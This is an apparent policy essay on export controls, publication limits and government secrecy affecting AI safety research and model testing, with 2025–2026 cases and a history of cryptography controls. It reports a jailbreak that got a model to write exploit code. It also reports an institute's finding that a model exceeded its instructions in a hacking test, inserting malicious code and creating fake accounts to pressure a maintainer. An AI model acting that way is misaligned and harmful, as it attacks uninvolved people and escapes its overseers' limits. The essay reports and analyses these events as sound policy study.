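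Publication restrictions face limits on agency authority as well as free speech objections. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency could decide a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has clear authority to classify private AI research or to restrict open weights and API access in general. They doubt that the Defense Production Act would help, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to stop people from sharing software. Commerce has stronger authority under export law when a model goes to a foreign person, but that law is a poor basis for banning purely domestic publication. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, MIRI's summary of their work, calls the analysis a starting point because the subject lies outside the supervising team's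 expertise.

### Export law in Europe and China

The EU's 2021 export regulation also exempts information in the public domain, but its research exemption is narrower than the American one. It covers "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to gain new knowledge rather than to reach a practical goal. A theory of how models store features would qualify more easily than a tool for blocking jailbreaks. The narrower exemption matters mostly before publication, and only for technology that the EU controls. The EU has no general deemed-export rule, so a professor in Paris can usually share controlled information with a foreign student there, except for some help with weapons-related work. Sending the information outside the EU may need a licence.

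British law is similar but protects research more explicitly. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may restrict ordinary scientific communication or the publication of information only as far as necessary. The UK also screens many foreign postgraduate students and researchers in sensitive subjects before they can get a visa. This can keep a student out of a project altogether, whereas a US university might admit the same student and then need a licence to share particular files with them.

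China's Export Control Law of 2020 is closer to the American approach. It covers technical data, and it applies both when controlled items leave the country and when Chinese citizens or organisations provide them to foreigners. In October 2026, China proposed adding more AI techniques to a catalogue that is separate from this law. Under that draft, a Chinese laboratory might need permission to discuss a listed, unpublished method with a foreign co-author, even though anyone abroad could use the method once it was published.

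## The case for restricting AI research, and which alignment work would be caught

Some of the people most worried about AI want governments to control far more research than current secrecy and export law covers. They argue that better algorithms make AI more capable, that published algorithms reach everyone, that some capabilities are too dangerous for everyone to have, and that nobody can take back a release. If all this is true, governments should review some research before publication and stop some of it altogether.

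### From better algorithms to irreversible release

An algorithm here means any technique for building or running a model, including its architecture and the way its developer trains it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold reduction each year.

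*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The MIRI team argues that such a limit could not stay effective on its own. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, in a little over four years a developer could use only 10²² operations to match a model that takes 10²⁴ today. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do that much training in about a week.

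Limits on chips would probably slow the use of new algorithms much more than their discovery. They might still be enough if new algorithms pay off only in very large training runs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, cites evidence that the benefit of several major innovations depends on scale. But he also cites a study of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method could reliably detect such small clusters.

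Algorithms are also easy to pass on. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. This supports a publication ban but also weakens the case for one, since rivals might learn a secret method anyway while outside researchers did not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, and that a stolen training recipe is little use without chips, data and engineers. Scher expects a ban to work mainly because most people obey the law, and guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure Scher calls speculative. It may also be too optimistic if AI systems do most of the research by the time of a ban, since AI systems are easier to copy and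 harder to detect than human researchers.

People who want to slow AI down disagree about whether secrecy would help. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Yet 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the group's proposal, Plan A, would publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques from frontier training centres. The group expects this openness to speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and make an agreement easier to enforce. Plan A would slow progress by prohibiting rapid, automated AI research.

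Even if algorithms spread, society might adapt by building defences, as it does with most dangerous technologies. The MIRI team replies that in some fields, such as biological weapons, attacking may take far fewer resources than defending, and that attackers may get a head start even where defence eventually wins. This argument is a good reason to restrict instructions for making a pathogen. It supports limits on general AI research only if general progress leads to superintelligence that humans cannot control, which the MIRI team believes and many others doubt. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether wider access to general improvements is good or bad for society.

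Waiting to impose restrictions is risky because publication can't be reversed, which was also a concern in the dispute over research on H5N1 bird flu. The MIRI team objects to waiting until a model shows a dangerous ability, because nobody can reliably predict when that will happen, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. This objection is more convincing for weights than for papers, because anyone with enough hardware can run published weights immediately, while someone still has to build a model with a published method. But restrictions also delay the correction of mistakes, which was slow for sparse autoencoders even with open publication.

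### What the main proposals would do

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes training methods that significantly increase general capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing power needed, along with better AI chips and ways of training outside monitored facilities. An international technical body would classify restricted research as "controlled", meaning it could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". No member country could fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

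Researchers could ask the body to clarify or move the boundary. In an emergency, its head could move the boundary immediately, and the change could last up to 30 days without the approval of the treaty's executive council. An alignment project could therefore become illegal partway through.

An earlier version of *Article VIII* was much broader. It covered any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make the models more capable or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient.

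Neither version exempts alignment or interpretability research by name. The November draft explicitly permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, but alignment researchers mostly study general-purpose models. Yet the MIRI team needs alignment research to continue, because one possible condition for lifting the restrictions is years of success in the field. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the technical body could authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety purposes. The drafters leave officials to decide which alignment projects to allow.

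Scher lists 28 ways to check whether countries and researchers obey such rules. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations already known to be high-risk, five concern the use of AI chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Besides submitting results for review before publication, researchers might have to register their plans in advance, let an AI system screen their code, and use monitored computers in secure buildings.

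Scher takes no position on which research to restrict and proposes no separate treatment for safety research. The high-risk category includes people whose legitimate work resembles restricted research. An alignment group that develops new training methods could fall into it, and might have to stop sharing code publicly as it works. Scher warns that poorly implemented rules could damage unrestricted research, and that governments could use them to suppress legitimate work. One of the 28 mechanisms would create more work for external evaluators, because unexplained improvements in a model's test results could reveal illegal research.

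RAND's framework is for companies that want to protect their own methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways attackers could obtain algorithmic secrets, and describe five levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers. The lower levels are mostly ordinary good security. The highest could require isolated facilities, intensive background checks, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. At each level above the lowest, companies would divide information further so that fewer people knew a complete method.

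The RAND report does not decide which methods deserve protection, and it makes no exception for safety techniques. It warns that a secret becomes harder to protect as more people work with it. A company that adopted the highest levels of protection would probably struggle to host evaluators like those now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Why alignment research is hard to exempt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began largely as safety research and became one of the main ways to make language models useful. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. People compared pairs of outputs, and a second network, called a reward model, learned to give higher scores to the outputs they preferred. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the reward model predicts:

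P(person prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two outputs have scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. The main model then learns to produce outputs with high scores.

In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give RLHF as an example of a valuable secret. A rival that obtained it before publication could have improved the usability and alignment of every language model it trained afterwards. These benefits are hard to separate because a model that does what people want is easier to control and easier to sell.

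A reviewer in 2017 would have struggled to foresee this, because Christiano's team worked with simulated robots and video games. Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict, which is a serious problem for any rule that classifies projects before they begin.

Making AI systems easier to control can also help people who want to misuse them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment work may increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but does not consider this sufficient reason to abandon alignment. It recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the method would help malicious users. This would burden researchers much less than prepublication review, though it would rely on them to judge their own work.

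Interpretability has the same problem. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), it can reveal why RLHF has failed and suggest improvements, but people could also use its tools to make models more deceptive or remove their safeguards. These uses are closely related. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, the same direction could make a model refuse more or less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a broader move from understanding models to changing them, for example by steering their outputs or removing dangerous abilities.

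Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in 2023 that interpretability research may become dangerous to publish if it succeeds. Soares supports the field and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI capabilities. But he expected researchers to find major capability improvements before they understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, and he thought they would need to start working in private before they found those improvements. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

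The record of sparse autoencoders since then supports Soares's guess that the danger was not close. But a private network might have excluded the university researchers who found some of the method's main weaknesses.

### Five cases under the draft treaty

Article VIII is fairly clear about tools that only study a model, but much less clear about tools that help train it.

| Work | November 2025 wording | Earlier wording |
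|---|---|---|
| A probe for deception | Clearly allowed | Clearly allowed |
| A sparse autoencoder | Allowed as a tool, but unclear if it reveals a better training method | Allowed as a tool, but a better training method that it reveals is caught |
| A better reward model | Clearly caught if it significantly increases general capabilities, otherwise unclear | Clearly caught if it increases capabilities at all |
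| A training-data filter | Unclear until reviewers know what it removes | Clearly caught if it improves capabilities or efficiency at all |
| A dangerous-capability test | Clearly allowed | Clearly allowed |

A probe for deception reads a model's internal activity without changing the model. Whether a restriction covers the probe could change if a developer used it in training, for example by penalising the model whenever the probe detected deception. The probe would then be part of a training method, and reviewers would have to assess whether that method made the model more capable.

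A sparse autoencoder also leaves the original model unchanged. If training one takes 12 hours on a single H100, it uses at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/200 of the 10²² at which the MIRI draft starts requiring monitoring. But suppose a researcher uses the autoencoder to find that a model wastes much of its capacity, and that a small change to training would fix this. The researcher could probably publish the list of features the autoencoder found but might not be allowed to publish the training change, even if readers could work it out from the list.

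A better reward model is the hardest case to classify because it is useful only for training. It fits the description of restricted research if it helps a model solve difficult problems in many fields, but it probably does not advance AI towards superintelligence if it only stops the model from flattering users. Most improvements are likely to fall between these two cases, since a reward model that recognises false answers more reliably can make a model both more honest and better at reasoning.

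A data filter's purpose matters more than its technique. Nearly identical code could remove virology papers, which makes a model less dangerous, or badly written text, which may make it better at almost everything. The November draft's definition of the methods behind frontier models still includes data curation and training after the initial run, but Article VIII no longer uses that definition.

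Dangerous-capability tests have the clearest support. The technical body could grant exceptions for safety evaluations and would test models itself. But outside evaluators would gain no right to access a model, because its owner would still decide who could test it. According to MIRI, the body would also keep the details of its own tests secret by default, and release them only if its head thought this necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

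The limits on computing power would affect current external research much less than the definition of restricted research would. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. By this estimate, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/4,000 of the monitoring threshold. Sheshadri and colleagues could have planted flaws in Llama this way without having to report the training.

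Experiments using more than 10²² operations would be limited to techniques on an approved list and would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to further train a model that predates the treaty. An outside team that invented a safer training method could therefore test it on small models, but would have to wait for officials to approve it before finding out whether it worked at scale.

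A worldwide halt would at least stop researchers' existing models from falling further behind the frontier, but it would also deprive them of more capable models to study and to use as research assistants. The MIRI team accepts that AI might be able to automate alignment research but considers it irresponsible to rely on this, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be misaligned. The team has also acknowledged in online discussion that it does not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII.

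### Open weights and biological weapons

Some people who fear an AI takeover don't want to restrict open weights. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay prompted by Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, but concludes that the benefits for safety probably outweigh this harm.

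Most of the estimate comes from a small added risk of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people. The author puts this added risk at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be 30,000, so a toll of 100,000 implies a risk of about 0.33% or a chance of much deadlier pandemics. The author stresses that the figure is very uncertain because it depends on how many people would attempt such an attack with at least some competence. One commenter doubts that many would, since terrorists rarely choose the most damaging methods. The estimate also assumes that closed models have good safeguards. If attackers could easily get the same help from a closed model, releasing an open one would add fewer deaths.

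The expected benefit of open weights comes from outside safety research and greater public awareness of AI. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects takeover and other AI risks to kill perhaps 20% of people. In a world of 8 billion, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so open weights would need to remove only 1/16,000 of the danger to offset a year's toll of 100,000 deaths. If the danger were a hundred times smaller, they would need to remove 1/160 of it. The essay does not estimate how much danger the extra research removes, so its conclusion depends heavily on the author's high estimate of the danger.

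The author does not campaign for the open release of such models, but thinks people who mainly worry about a takeover should not campaign against it either. Better access to closed models would weaken the case for open release, because researchers could do more of the same work without the risk to the public. The new arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI give better access to only a small number of evaluators.

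Another commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, such as DeepSeek-R1, and could get most of the benefit from small ones. Later research only partly supports this. Sheshadri's and Armstrong's teams learned a lot from models with about 70 billion parameters or fewer. But in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, only the two largest models became misaligned consistently, so small models alone would have given much weaker evidence of misalignment.

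Some precautions would reduce the risk while preserving much of the research value. The essay suggests that removing virology from the training data, or making a model unlearn it, might cut the danger by a factor of two or three. Attackers could train the model on the missing material, but this would take extra effort and might work less well. At this level of capability, companies that make DNA could remove most of the danger by screening customers and orders more strictly.

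The author would oppose open release once models could speed up algorithmic progress by perhaps 1.5 times, spread and sustain themselves without human help, or greatly accelerate the development of new biological weapons. METR estimates that by autumn 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. This is slightly different from algorithmic progress, but it suggests that the best closed models are near or past the first limit, and the best open models are only months behind. The author's argument for tolerating open release may therefore soon stop applying to the most capable open models, though it would still apply to the smaller ones that most safety researchers use.

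## What export controls and secrecy did to AI testing in 2025 and 2026

US export law hindered AI testing even before the government applied it to an AI model, first through much older rules on germs and toxins.

### Tests for biological risk

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators ask it to design pathogen sequences and draft laboratory protocols. They record the information it provides and how easily they got past its safeguards. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out that these records may be controlled information. The EAR, the main US export rules, cover proprietary information about how to produce ricin or the Nipah virus, for example. The stricter military rules, ITAR, cover pathogens modified for use as weapons.

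Many leading biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or citizens of EU countries. Under the deemed-export rule, an American red-teamer in Washington who sends results to a British colleague in Palo Alto may be exporting them to the United Kingdom. A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. A company can delay its release, leave out the foreign experts, or share the results and risk prosecution.

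The EAR, however, require no licence for many exports of biological technology to the 43 members of the Australia Group, a set of mostly Western countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. Under ITAR, even the special exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude biological agents. Both licensing agencies can issue authorisations that last several years, so a company that plans ahead may have to wait only once. But these authorisations name the foreign recipients, so a company that recruits a new foreign expert shortly before a launch would probably have to apply again.

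Another rule forbids Americans anywhere in the world from providing a service they know may assist the design of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this should not apply to good-faith tests, but BIS had issued no guidance confirming that. A careful researcher might therefore avoid the most informative questions.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. This is good evidence that the rules caused trouble for at least one developer, though OpenAI has an interest in lighter regulation. Bloomfield and colleagues do not identify any test that a company cancelled or cut short. Most of the loss may come from companies never inviting some experts, and nobody has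 counted those experts.

Export law also gives companies a reason to test. If a public model passed controlled biological information to a foreign user, the developer could be responsible for an illegal export. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want the agencies to make testing easier, partly through licence exceptions, but still keep companies worried about what their models might reveal.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

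In the biological cases, the controls applied to information that a model might produce. In June 2026, the Commerce Department went further and controlled access to the models themselves.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend software against attack.

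On Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

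Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The administration's explanation came out later through the press. It said that Amazon had warned of a jailbreak and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds a different worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

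Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. On 30 June it gave a fuller and slightly more concerning account, saying that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

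Anthropic then tried the same exploit on eight other models, and all of them could write the demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the directive kept little from foreign attackers that they could not get elsewhere, at least with this technique. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself while its best product was off the market. The result also doesn't address the worry about Mythos 5, which a foreign partner could use without any jailbreak.

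The affair began with external red-teaming by Amazon's researchers. Anthropic objected that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release a new model. A developer that fears a recall might invite fewer outsiders to attack its models. Anthropic has so far done the opposite by opening a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Remote access as an export

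The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. One provision lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence for items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

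Mayer Brown considers the directive novel in several ways. Commerce had never before controlled an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power. Nobody had used the military intelligence rule to cover every foreign person in the world.

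For external research, the most important point is whether remote access counts as an export. If a professor in Toronto receives an export by prompting a closed model, the Commerce Department can end that access with one letter to the developer. The exclusions for published information and fundamental research would help little, because even if they cover the professor's paper, they don't cover the closed model.

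Four members of Congress from both parties questioned the directive in a letter on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, who could restore access, and by what criteria. Five days later, the legal software company Legion sued the government because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models, according to SC Magazine UK. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

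### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 approved institutions, all American. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the controls on Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls.

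| Who | From 12 June | From 26 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| US users of Fable 5 | No access, because Anthropic had switched it off | No access | Access from 1 July |
| Foreign users of Fable 5 | No access without a licence | No access without a licence | Access from 1 July |
| Approved US organisations using Mythos 5 | No access, because Anthropic had switched it off | Access, including for their foreign staff | Access |
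| Anthropic's foreign staff | Neither model without a licence | Mythos 5 only | Both models |
| Foreign partners and public bodies seeking Mythos 5 | No access without a licence | No access without a licence | No licence needed, but Anthropic was still settling access with the government |

The model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because limiting access to approved users addressed the fear of leaks to China, whereas Fable 5 was for the public and needed a technical fix.

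Anthropic made that fix by training a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, and Fable 5 passes these to an older model. Security researchers who regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July therefore got a slightly less useful tool.

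Anthropic also made four commitments: to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, to supply staff and computing power for joint research, and to work towards a common industry standard. It will also show officials its threat intelligence reports before publication, though it did not say that officials could block publication. The four commitments include nothing for university researchers or foreign safety institutes. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic described a test that another developer could apply to its own model to avoid the same treatment.

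Informal limits continued after the formal ones ended. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, more than two months after the licence requirement ended.

UK AISI's position in June is less clear. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had tested both models before release. The minister did not say whether the institute still had them. Under the directive, the institute's foreign staff would have needed a licence.

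The three-week loss of access showed that outsiders can lose a closed model within hours, for reasons the government need not give, and that a rule about foreigners can shut out Americans too. The University of Surrey observed that users in allied countries had no warning. The damage to research was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Hardly anyone could have built a long project on it, and researchers could fall back on older Claude models.

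A lasting control would probably have worked differently, because Anthropic would have had time to build nationality checks and let Americans back in. Foreign researchers would still have been shut out, and mixed teams would have had to divide their work. The June episode is poor evidence of how many of them would have moved to open models or given up. It is equally poor evidence on safety, because nobody has shown either that the shutdown prevented an attack or that it could not have.

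### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable US organisations did get the model, the Financial Times reported. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials suspected that the company was deferring to the Trump administration, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, but nobody had yet produced evidence of a US request. The British government pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

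Evidence of US pressure appeared later that month, although it concerned other models. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The White House wanted to ensure that US systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

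If the official was right, the policy would have covered Mythos 5.1 and would explain Anthropic's silence. It would also have covered GPT-6 Astra, but the institute still received that model. US testers may have finished with GPT-6 Astra in time, or Anthropic may have been more cautious because it had recently been under an export control. US pressure is a plausible but unconfirmed reason for the Mythos 5.1 decision.

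The White House asked only to review models first, but a company that launches as soon as the US review ends leaves no time for anyone else to test the model before release. UK AISI can still test it after launch, but that is too late to influence the decision to release it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models (story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The reversal permits companies to share their models but does not require them to, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's later models reached the institute before release.

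The AI Security Institute's record suggests what would be lost through such an exclusion. In July 2026 the institute discovered that Mythos 5 had gone far beyond its instructions during a hacking test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model tried to insert malicious code into real software and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the change. The institute published a report on the incident and studied why the model had behaved this way. The incident can also be used to argue for restricting access, because the testing exposed uninvolved people to an attack.

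US testers may not be able to fill the gap. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that UK AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thinks an institute has no real power if it depends on companies volunteering their models. He wants governments to make independent testing compulsory.

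### A review process that outsiders cannot read

President Trump signed an order on frontier models on 2 June, ten days before the directive. It called for a voluntary process in which developers would give the government their models 30 days before release. Chatham House reports that lobbying cut this period from 90 days. The order also ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. But when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request in late June, its executives said the voluntary process did not exist yet.

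The White House finalised the framework with the companies in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for which organisations get early access to their most powerful models. The White House insists that participation is voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. After the June directive, though, companies have good reason to treat a government request as more than optional.

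*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that a classified threshold decides which models the order covers. An evaluator planning a study of a new model therefore cannot tell whether the government might delay it. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials hold Anthropic and OpenAI to the same standard, a question the four members of Congress raised. When a foreign institute does not get to test a model, as happened to UK AISI with Mythos 5.1, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason was the framework, a private request or the company's own choice.

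The quality of the government's tests is hidden too. Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". This may well be true, but the claim comes from the company that CAISI was testing, which doesn't give the method or the results.

There is a case for some of this secrecy. A published threshold for hacking skills would show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and might tempt companies to train models that score just below it. These reasons apply to the details of the tests but not to the procedure, such as who decides, how long a review may last and how a company or evaluator can appeal.

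The EU has published its procedure, so European evaluators can read the rules. RUSI notes that Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act give the European Commission's AI Office powers to request documents, evaluate models and appoint independent experts. Companies are still reluctant to open their models to a body that also regulates them.

### Open weights

Neither the June directive nor the August framework restricted open-weight models, so a researcher who was training probes on Llama or Qwen in June lost no access to them. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that people who knew about the White House meeting told reporters the same.

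Neither the United States nor China has adopted a ban on publishing weights. The US government considered one and rejected it, and China's October catalogue was only a draft. The United States adopted the November rule on remote access to chips, but that rule affects open models only indirectly. But the US exemption for open weights is part of a framework that the White House has not published, and officials could narrow the exemption without telling the researchers who rely on it.

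Controls on closed models may make open ones more important. RUSI expects other countries to respond to the events of June by relying more on open weights and building national models. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Using Qwen would protect its researchers from US controls on closed models, but would leave them dependent on Chinese companies for new versions.

In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, argued that Britain should depend on neither. He proposed that the institute lead the training of a British model for millions of pounds instead of billions of dollars. British researchers would then have weights that no foreign government could withhold, which is enough for much interpretability research. At that price, the model would almost certainly lag well behind Mythos 5, so UK AISI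 would still need American companies' permission to study the most dangerous abilities.

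## What controls on cryptography and security research did

The June 2026 directive was the first US export control on an AI model, but the government had tried to restrict cryptography, the science of codes, from the 1970s until 2000. Officials feared that published research would help foreign governments hide their messages. Researchers replied that banks, businesses and citizens needed the same research to protect their own.

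A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number, the key, and for most of history the sender and receiver had to share the key in advance. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone can overhear. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon developed RSA, an encryption method that became one of the main ways to protect internet traffic. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material. It still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes.

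### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference with more of his group's work. Meyer, who gave only his home address, warned that the authors and the IEEE could face prosecution under arms export law. Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) reports that the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, later cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

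Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal, but warned Hellman that if he lost in court, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had planned to present their own papers. The lawyer advised against it because a long court case would be harder on a new PhD than on a tenured professor. Hellman gave the talks on 10 October while the students stood on stage with him, and the government took no action.

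The secrecy orders that followed had more legal force. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the patent office forbade Davida to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reason, end date or means of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

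Justice Department lawyers concluded in an internal memo that ITAR, the military export rules, violated the Constitution where they stopped private scientists from disclosing ideas about cryptography. Pierce points out in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984) that the memo was not binding. The NSA continued to argue that the rules applied to publications.

### Voluntary review

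Inman first tried to get a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but Congress wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade. He then turned to the universities. At his request, the American Council on Education set up a nine-person group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel.

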